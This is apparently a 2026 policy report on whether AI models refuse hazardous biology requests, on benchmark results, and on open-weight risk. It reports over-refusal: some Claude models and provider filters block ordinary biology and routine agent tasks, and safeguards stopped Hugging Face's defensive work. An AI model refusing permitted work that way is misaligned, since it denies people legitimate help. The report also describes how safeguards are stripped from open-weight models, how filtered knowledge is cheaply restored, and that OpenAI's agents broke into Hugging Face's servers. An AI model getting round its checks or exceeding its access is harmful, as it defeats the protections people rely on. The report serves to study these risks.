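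The R1 reports establish fairly well that a widely available model complied with harmful requests with little resistance, although at least one older open-weight model did too. The evidence specific to biology comes from a competitor, which published refusal counts for 24 questions and judged the R1 models too weak to create a materially new risk. That judgement doesn't apply to DeepSeek's later models, such as V4 Pro, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier. By July 2026, CAISI was also directly testing whether GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, would refuse sensitive biological questions.

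## Tests that compare refusals across many models

Anthropic's published results on R1 and biology covered 24 questions and three models. Finding out how unusual a permissive model is requires asking many models the same biological questions under the same conditions. Three research groups published such tests between May and July 2026. They measured somewhat different things, and two of the groups got nearly opposite results for one model.

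### How researchers build a refusal test

SecureBio's test, BioTIER, covers the most models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology and related fields wrote all 542 questions by hand. Expert reviewers checked the questions in three rounds and kept only those they agreed on. The team then looked for gaps in coverage, partly with a language model, and wrote more questions to fill them. The questions deliberately vary in length, tone and technical detail, because a model could do well just by reacting to alarming words if every dangerous question contained one.

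A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on dangerous questions, so a test needs harmless ones too. In BioTIER, models should refuse 398 questions and answer the other 144. The 398 include 149 about research knowledge that Marshall and colleagues would make available to verified scientists but not to the general public. Not everyone would restrict that knowledge. If a developer's model answered those 149 questions for everybody and reliably refused the remaining 249, it would score 63% on the 398, so a middling score may partly reflect a different policy rather than a faulty safeguard.

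Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. SecureBio therefore put each question to each model ten times and averaged the results. With 52 models, this produced about 280,000 responses, too many for people to read, so software graded them. SecureBio counted a refusal if the service reported that it had blocked the exchange. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged by majority vote whether the response contained the specific thing the question asked for. General remarks on a related subject counted as a refusal.

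The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged. They come from developers whose models SecureBio was testing, so each could have been biased towards its own developer, but one biased grader could not have changed a result without a second vote.

### SecureBio's results for 52 models

Refusal rates for hazardous questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across the models. SecureBio first tested the models between 6 April and 24 June 2026, and retested four on 2 July.

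| Model | Developer | Weights | Refused, first test | Refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 41.1% | – |
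| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 5.6% | – |

The models that refused most often were closed, but many other closed models were permissive. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the hazardous questions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Three models from the French developer Mistral refused about one in ten. Newer models from Google and OpenAI refused more often than their older ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9 to 12%, and its Gemini 3 models refused 45 to 54% when first tested. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused 11 to 26%, and its GPT-5 generation refused 47 to 73%.

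The strictest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, answered more than half of the questions that SecureBio thinks no general user should get answered. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, each refused fewer than 30% of these questions when SecureBio tested them in June. Both models were recent then, so permissiveness is not limited to older models.

Models differed more in how many questions they refused than in which ones. A stricter model usually refused nearly everything a more permissive one did, along with many other questions, although xAI's Grok models were an exception. A model that refuses 95% of all questions may still answer most of those on one subject. Marshall and colleagues found gaps like this even in the strictest models and did not name the subjects, for safety reasons.

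A model's rank depends on which other models are in the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 models. Beam ranked second, refusing 64.6% of the hazardous questions, but about 20 models in SecureBio's own panel scored higher.

The grantmakers Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving funded BioTIER, and several AI firms, which Marshall and colleagues don't name, helped pay to develop it. According to the paper, no funder had a role in the questions, method or analysis, or reviewed the manuscript before submission. It would still help to know which firms paid, because a firm with strict models benefits from a test that rewards refusal. However, BioTIER also penalises refusing harmless questions, and the strictest firm did worst on that half of the test.

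### Scores that changed within weeks

SecureBio repeated its test on 2 July with the same questions and grading, about seven weeks after it first tested Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 28 percentage points because Google had added refusals to its API. GPT-5.5's score fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, for reasons that are less clear. Claude Opus 4.8's score barely changed from its first test in late May.

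These changes were large enough to reverse the order of some models. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous questions was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in May and 21 points lower in July. Since SecureBio tested the 52 models on different days over almost three months, small differences in the ranking mean little. A firm that uses a published table to identify the least-safeguarded capable model may pick the wrong one because the table is out of date.

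Google's change also had little effect on legitimate users. The share of harmless questions that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

### Harmless questions that the strictest models refused

Over-refusal means refusing a request that a model should answer. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the hazardous questions than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86% and 90%.

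SecureBio attributes most of this to misjudgements of borderline questions, and its data largely support that. Of the 144 harmless questions, 60 are close to a dangerous subject and 84 are ordinary biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 of the 144 in at least seven of ten attempts, and 23 of those 33 were close to a dangerous subject. But the other ten were ordinary biology, so the model consistently refused about one ordinary question in eight. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

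Over-refusal matters to the futility claim because it is a drawback of safeguards. If strict refusals did nothing to stop a determined user, blocking harmless questions would bring no benefit in return. Even if strict refusals do help, firms have reason to look for safeguards that block fewer harmless questions, and the results for Gemini and Beam suggest that this is possible at moderate levels of strictness. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, but no model in SecureBio's panel with a refusal rate above 90% answered a similar share.

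### RefusalBench and the refusal of legitimate research

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote *RefusalBench* from the scientist's point of view. They work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company whose researchers had seen one provider usefully answer a request that another flatly refused in the same week. They focus on automated protein design, in which a language model runs a chain of specialised programs and a single refusal can stop it.

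The test consists of 141 protein-design tasks in 47 sets of three. Within a set, only the target protein changes. One target is a harmless human protein, another comes from a germ that calls for careful handling, and the third comes from a source under the strictest controls. If a model helps with the human protein but refuses when the target is dangerous, the target must have caused the refusal. The researchers ran each task five times on 19 models and had three other models grade the responses. They chose graders from companies with no model in the main test, and used substitute graders when they later added a model from one of those companies.

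Refusal rates on RefusalBench ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The range is similar to SecureBio's, but the two tests measure different things. SecureBio's BioTIER has 398 hazardous questions that a general-purpose model should refuse, so a high refusal rate on them counts in a model's favour. Weidener and colleagues' 141 RefusalBench tasks are all requests that a working scientist might make, including those with dangerous targets, so a high refusal rate may only mean that the model is hard to use for biology.

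Weidener and colleagues distinguish useful caution from blanket refusal by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for the most dangerous ones. They also give each model 15 plainly harmful requests that any well-designed model should refuse.

| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Difference in points | Refused, plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
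| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most overall but hardly distinguished harmless proteins from dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best, though it ranked seventh for overall refusals. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, refusals of tasks with harmless targets more than doubled. Refusals of tasks with the most dangerous targets did not increase, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

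The 15 plainly harmful requests are the most informative part of the study for the weakest-link argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 8% of the 141 research tasks but 96% of the plainly harmful requests, so its low overall refusal rate does not make it a permissive model. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 were permissive, each refusing a plainly harmful request just once in 75 attempts.

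Kimi K2.6 looked like one of the strictest models in the world on RefusalBench, where it refused 94.6% of Weidener and colleagues' research tasks, but it looked permissive a few weeks later on SecureBio's BioTIER, where it refused fewer than 30% of hazardous questions. Protein design may have triggered refusals that other subjects did not. Weidener and colleagues also gave every model an opening instruction and reached some models through intermediary services, so the instruction or a host's filter could have contributed.

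### Provider and country

Weidener and colleagues tested whether a model's refusals depend on its provider or on where its developer is based. After adjusting for the type of task and the danger of the target, they found that the odds of refusal, meaning the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal, were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other providers' models. Their most cautious calculation, which accounts for the small number of models, gives a range of about 6 to 78. For targets of intermediate risk, Anthropic's models refused 93% of tasks, compared with 17% for the others.

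This finding is more about Anthropic than about providers in general. The researchers compared Anthropic with all the other companies, and found no clear grouping by company once they set Anthropic aside. They also think the effect comes from Anthropic's service as a whole. The stated reason for nearly all its refusals was a safety policy, which suggests a filter with a few standard replies.

The developer's country did not predict refusals of tasks with harmless targets. The median rate was 4.3% for the American models and 1.5% for the Asian ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it included only one model from the European Union, Mistral Large 3, too few for reliable conclusions about European models as a group. But the three models that refused almost none of the plainly harmful requests came from the United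 States, France and China.

### Agents and the filters around them

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents instead of chatbots in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard was not obvious from the wording. They ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

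Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. The researchers deliberately made the hazards hard to spot, so this result reflects less badly on the safeguards than it otherwise would. But combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), and most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model started the task. GPT-5.5 itself refused 4% of the routine tasks, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. The researchers concluded that the filters mostly respond to wording.

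LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the test, later reported that the version of Grok 4.6 then in service did best of all the models it had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. It attributed this more to the model itself than to any filter. LatchBio is a software vendor and this is its own account, but the result is consistent with SecureBio's finding that a model's refusals can change while its name stays the same.

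### What a refusal score leaves out

For their main results, all three groups classify each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, but many responses fall in between. When Weidener and colleagues graded more finely, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help, with caveats or omissions, on 64% of the tasks with the most dangerous targets and full help on 16%. Half of the 18 most advanced models in their test often gave partial help. Such help could be nearly everything the user wanted with a disclaimer, or little more than a pointer to harmless background.

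SecureBio's graders also do not check whether an answer is correct. In a trial published in February 2026, novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. Joe Torres, a co-author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced "answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

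SecureBio asks single questions in English and doesn't try to get past refusals. A determined user would keep trying, so strict models probably score better than they should. This hardly affects the scores of permissive models, because those models seldom refuse. Developers can also request access to the questions and could train a model to refuse those specifically. SecureBio has withheld some questions to detect this.

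Researchers who test a model through a provider's service are also testing the service's filters and any instructions the host adds. Weidener and colleagues tried four other sets of opening instructions on five models. Refusal rates for the two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, but the rates for the other three changed by 27 to 87 points, mainly because an instruction to be cautious made them refuse far more. A host can therefore make a permissive model much stricter by adding such an instruction.

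An open-weight model's score applies only to the copy the researchers tested, because the developer loses control of the safeguards on release, as Guerra notes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Even gpt-oss-120B's score of 47.1% does not guarantee how another copy will behave.

### Whether a refused user can find a permissive model

The first premise of the weakest-link argument is that a user refused by one model can reach another that will help. If help means a substantive answer to a direct question, the premise was clearly true in mid-2026. Tests by SecureBio and by Weidener and colleagues used different questions and graders, and both found models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek that rarely refused.

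Permissive models were also common. In SecureBio's first round of tests, 30 of the 52 models refused fewer than half of the hazardous questions, and nine of the ten developers had at least one such model. Anthropic had two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Fixing or removing a single "weakest link", such as DeepSeek-V3.1, would therefore have left users with many other permissive models to choose from. Many of these were old or small, though, and may not have been capable enough to matter.

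In the formula for remaining help, p is the chance that a model helps. SecureBio's results put p at about 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3.1 when a person simply asks. A determined user could probably raise Claude's figure, but DeepSeek's is already close to 1. The difference is therefore probably smaller for determined users, who matter most, and none of these tests measures how much smaller.

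## Why an open-weight model's safeguards cannot be relied on

Some open-weight models refuse hazardous requests fairly often. Beam, the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection, refused nearly two-thirds of BioTIER's hazardous questions. In Reflection's tests covering many kinds of harm, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. These figures describe Beam as Reflection released it, but a determined user can change the model before using it.

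### What changes when the weights are public

Filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to someone who runs a model privately, and a host can apply them only to its own customers. A private copy has only the safeguards that the developer trained into it, and the user can remove some of those with further training.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro stricter in mid-2026, it could change the model for its API customers because it ran the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it and pass it on. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also says that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. So a developer that underestimates how dangerous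 its open-weight model is can't correct the mistake after release.

In the formula for remaining help, trained refusal lowers p, the chance that a model helps. For an open-weight model and a determined user, it mostly raises s, the burden of switching, because the user has to remove the refusals or find a copy from which someone else has removed them. In the earlier example, safeguards on both A and B reduced U, the user's uplift, to 5. Suppose B has open weights and removing its refusals adds 5 to s. B then always helps, its net help is 45, and U is 25. Without any safeguards on B, U would be 30, so B's refusal training reduces this user's uplift by only 5.

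An open-weight model can therefore refuse most hazardous questions in a test and still be a permissive model.

### How easily people have removed safeguards

In a 2026 study, Guerra's team at RAND tested a few open-weight models and found that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra told RAND that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models. She said that "many capable actors" could obtain a highly capable model and remove its refusals.

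Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, presented a standard set of attacks called TamperBench in August 2026. They tried it on 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of all 21. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once someone modifies it. The university's examples of possible harm are disinformation, scam emails and hazardous chemicals, not biological weapons. But developers usually train models to refuse biological requests in much the same way as other harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect those refusals to be harder to defeat.

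A user may not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of modified versions of advanced open-weight models, with the safeguards deliberately removed, are already available. Hundreds of them are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the family that includes the strictest open-weight model in SecureBio's panel.

Removing refusals may not be "trivial" for the largest models. According to CTC Sentinel, the process is uncertain at frontier scale and can often degrade the model. A user might then get a model that answers everything but is worse at the task, so c, the value of its full help, would fall as p rose. The largest models also need a lot of computing power to run.

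Guerra said closed models are not tamper-free either, and Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the TamperBench team, said the problems her team found may not be unique to open models. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice an attack and repair the safeguard for everyone.

This makes testing before release more important for open-weight models, but most developers have done little testing suited to these models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices they propose, and most met none.

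### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The main alternative to refusal training is to filter the training data. Filtering lowers c instead of p, so the model may still comply fully with a harmful request, but its help is less useful.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase with more specialised material. A weaker version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The two-stage filtering added less than 1% to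 the computing needed for training.

The researchers gave the models a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%, where guessing would score 25%. The filtered models did much worse but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

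Legitimate users probably lose more than "no loss of unrelated abilities" suggests. Since the test questions are harmless in themselves, a model that can no longer answer them has lost knowledge that a virologist might want. The models were also small (6.9 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion), and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with other models of their size.

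Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information along with a question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. The user would need to find a source for that information, but the model could then explain it and apply it to the user's problem. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, partly made up for this weakness, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood attacks that combined several approaches.

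### What it costs to undo the filtering

The 10,000 steps cover 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to retrain a language model, and they note that some people would have neither. Much of the protection therefore comes from the difficulty of getting the data and skill, which could still be a serious obstacle for a novice working alone.

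Maiwald and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, also ran an experiment on protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers often release them with open weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

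Filtering worked better as the models grew. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. But further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it might be considerably higher for a much larger model, but nobody has measured this. A novice would have less use for a protein model than for a chatbot, so the result is more relevant to trained scientists.

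Other results are similarly mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the useful material. They found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger and holds up against retraining. But they warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through, and they call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters. Scale AI, working with SecureBio and several other institutions, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered biological model and that common techniques can recover it.

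A developer can also try to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this could yield two models, one for the public and one with the full knowledge for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) similarly aims to let developers deploy capable models widely while controlling access to their dual-use abilities.

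Despite its limits, filtering probably protects better than refusal training against someone with a private copy. Suppose it cuts B's c from 60 to 30 in the earlier example, with A's safeguards still in place. B's net help falls to 20, the same as the user's baseline, so the user turns to the older model C and U is 5. If the user can restore B's full ability at an extra burden of 20, U is 10, still well below the 25 that remained when B relied on refusals alone.

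### The case for open weights

Many organisations accept these risks because open weights have large benefits. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the US government not to prohibit open-weight models. The letter had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and 77 three days later (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*). By 3 August it had more than 270, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on Deep Ignorance.

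Much of the letter is about independence and cost. Universities and small firms can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying for the most expensive one. They can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its terms. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model directly. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could examine how filtering changes them.

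The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They also want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'.

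Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, had a practical reason to agree. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, it tried to investigate with advanced Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company used open-weight models to help instead. This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, but both this case and the letter's argument about arming defenders come from cybersecurity.

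### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. After some people accused the firm of wanting a ban to protect its business, Dario Amodei replied in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control over their own systems.

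He disagreed about safety, arguing that open-weight models may pose a higher risk of misuse because they are very difficult to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He also doubted that wide access to capable models would favour defenders. He worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

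The comparison with biology is a fair objection to the letter's argument. A company can repair a software flaw soon after finding it, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. Amodei's fast attacker is hypothetical, however, and most people who have tried to make a biological weapon have failed at the physical work. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but it is less clear how it could show whether attackers or defenders across a society would gain more.

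He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He did not assume that open-weight models would fail, and he mentioned modular training as a promising way to make them safer.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones and many other signatories sell services built on them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google still depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, so commercial interest explains their position less easily.

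### Open weights and Chinese origin

The dispute began with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was nearly as capable as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to that release. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers currently dominate open-weight AI, so it is easy to confuse "open-weight" with "Chinese".

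OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind release open-weight models too, and the loss of control is the same whoever publishes the weights. A Chinese developer that kept its weights private could use filters, monitoring and bans just as an American one can.

A ban on Chinese models in American businesses would therefore do little to prevent biological misuse. Amodei wrote that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A rule about corporate software would hardly deter someone planning an attack, who could also use an American open-weight model.

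The developer's country matters more for regulation before release. The United States could require OpenAI or Meta to test a model before publishing its weights, but it cannot require this of a developer in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without such cooperation, a foreign website could still offer a model that failed an American test, and people in the United States could download it.

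## How far permissive models trail in biology

The second premise of the weakest-link argument is that the permissive model is capable enough for the task. If it isn't, its availability on a foreign website doesn't undermine a strict firm's safeguards. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek R1 was not capable enough in early 2025. Permissive models have improved a great deal since then, but so have the strict firms' models. Analysts usually express the gap between them as a lag in months, averaged over coding, mathematics and other subjects. In biology, the lag seems to be shorter than that average, at least when the models only have to answer questions.

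### How a gap in scores becomes a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

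The result depends heavily on what counts as significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous rule. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, since it is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

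CAISI (2026) arrived at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April 2026. It adapted item response theory, a method for scoring examinations that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The chance P that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities that best fit the results and put them on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

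In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. But developers can train towards public tests, and some of CAISI's tests were private. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, says public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosts that may serve degraded versions. Epoch says its own estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Six to eight months therefore seems a fairer general estimate than four.

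Neither figure exactly measures how far permissive models trail, because closed models can be permissive too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only partly permissive, but it scored less than two points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index. A user whose questions it answered in May 2026 would therefore have given up almost no capability by choosing it.

### A smaller gap in science

CAISI's results for V4 Pro vary a lot by subject:

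| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 74% | 5 |

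The gaps in science are small. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research problems, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 72%. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro was never more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5.

V4 Pro may be further behind in science than these scores suggest. Top scores on GPQA-Diamond are close to the maximum, so a 6-point gap means V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. The three widest gaps were on tests that DeepSeek left out of its own report. Only two of CAISI's tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, were held out from developers, and neither covers science. The science tests also mix biology with physics and chemistry, so a model could do well on them and still be mediocre at virology.

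### Direct tests of biology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is more relevant. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting failed experiments, and leave out overtly hazardous material. In April, SecureBio (2026) gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have outscored them all.

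According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam itself also scored 52%, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, and human experts averaged 21.1%. On a companion test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, GLM-5.2 60.7%, and three other models, including Kimi K3, 60%. V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, which were all permissive in SecureBio's refusal test, scored about as well on practical virology as a leading closed model from the same spring.

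Different testers produced the virology scores, and SecureBio also uses a version of the test without images, so a difference of a point or two means little. Refusals complicate the comparison too. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test, so an ordinary user would have got very little from it, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. It may know more than its rivals, or it may have answered only the easier questions.

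The leading closed models may still be well ahead in rarer knowledge. World-Class Bio tests facts and reasoning that only a handful of specialists have mastered. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 54% on the virology test.

SecureBio also tested Sol as an agent that uses biological software to complete long tasks. On one of the most sensitive tasks, a version without safeguards did better than any earlier model, while the version intended for launch refused outright. These tasks are more like CAISI's software and cybersecurity tests, where V4 Pro was furthest behind, than like a quiz. Permissive models may therefore trail by more on computer-based biological work than on biology questions. The comparison is only suggestive, because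 skill at software doesn't guarantee skill at biology.

For the same reason, estimates from cybersecurity can't substitute for biological ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on hacking tasks and simulated networks. From those tests, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The public dashboard that SecureBio launched in 2026 is a better basis for biology. It covers nine developers and includes a biology index built with the same method as Epoch's, so analysts could calculate a lag from it in the same way.

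### Why a high score is not uplift

A model can beat experts on a written test without being of practical help to anyone. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They argue that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because the tests omit so much of the real work. They point in particular to manual skill, learned by practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

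Ho and Berg still take the risk seriously despite these omissions. They suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to laboratories. In June 2025 they concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its protections as a precaution. They also found no published biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so outsiders knew least about some of the developers whose models SecureBio later found most permissive.

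*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger sceptical case. It examines four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One did not compare chatbots with the internet, and none of the other three showed a statistically significant gain over it. The paper also cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that an attack would require. It calls for future studies to follow the whole path from intention to release instead of stopping at information.

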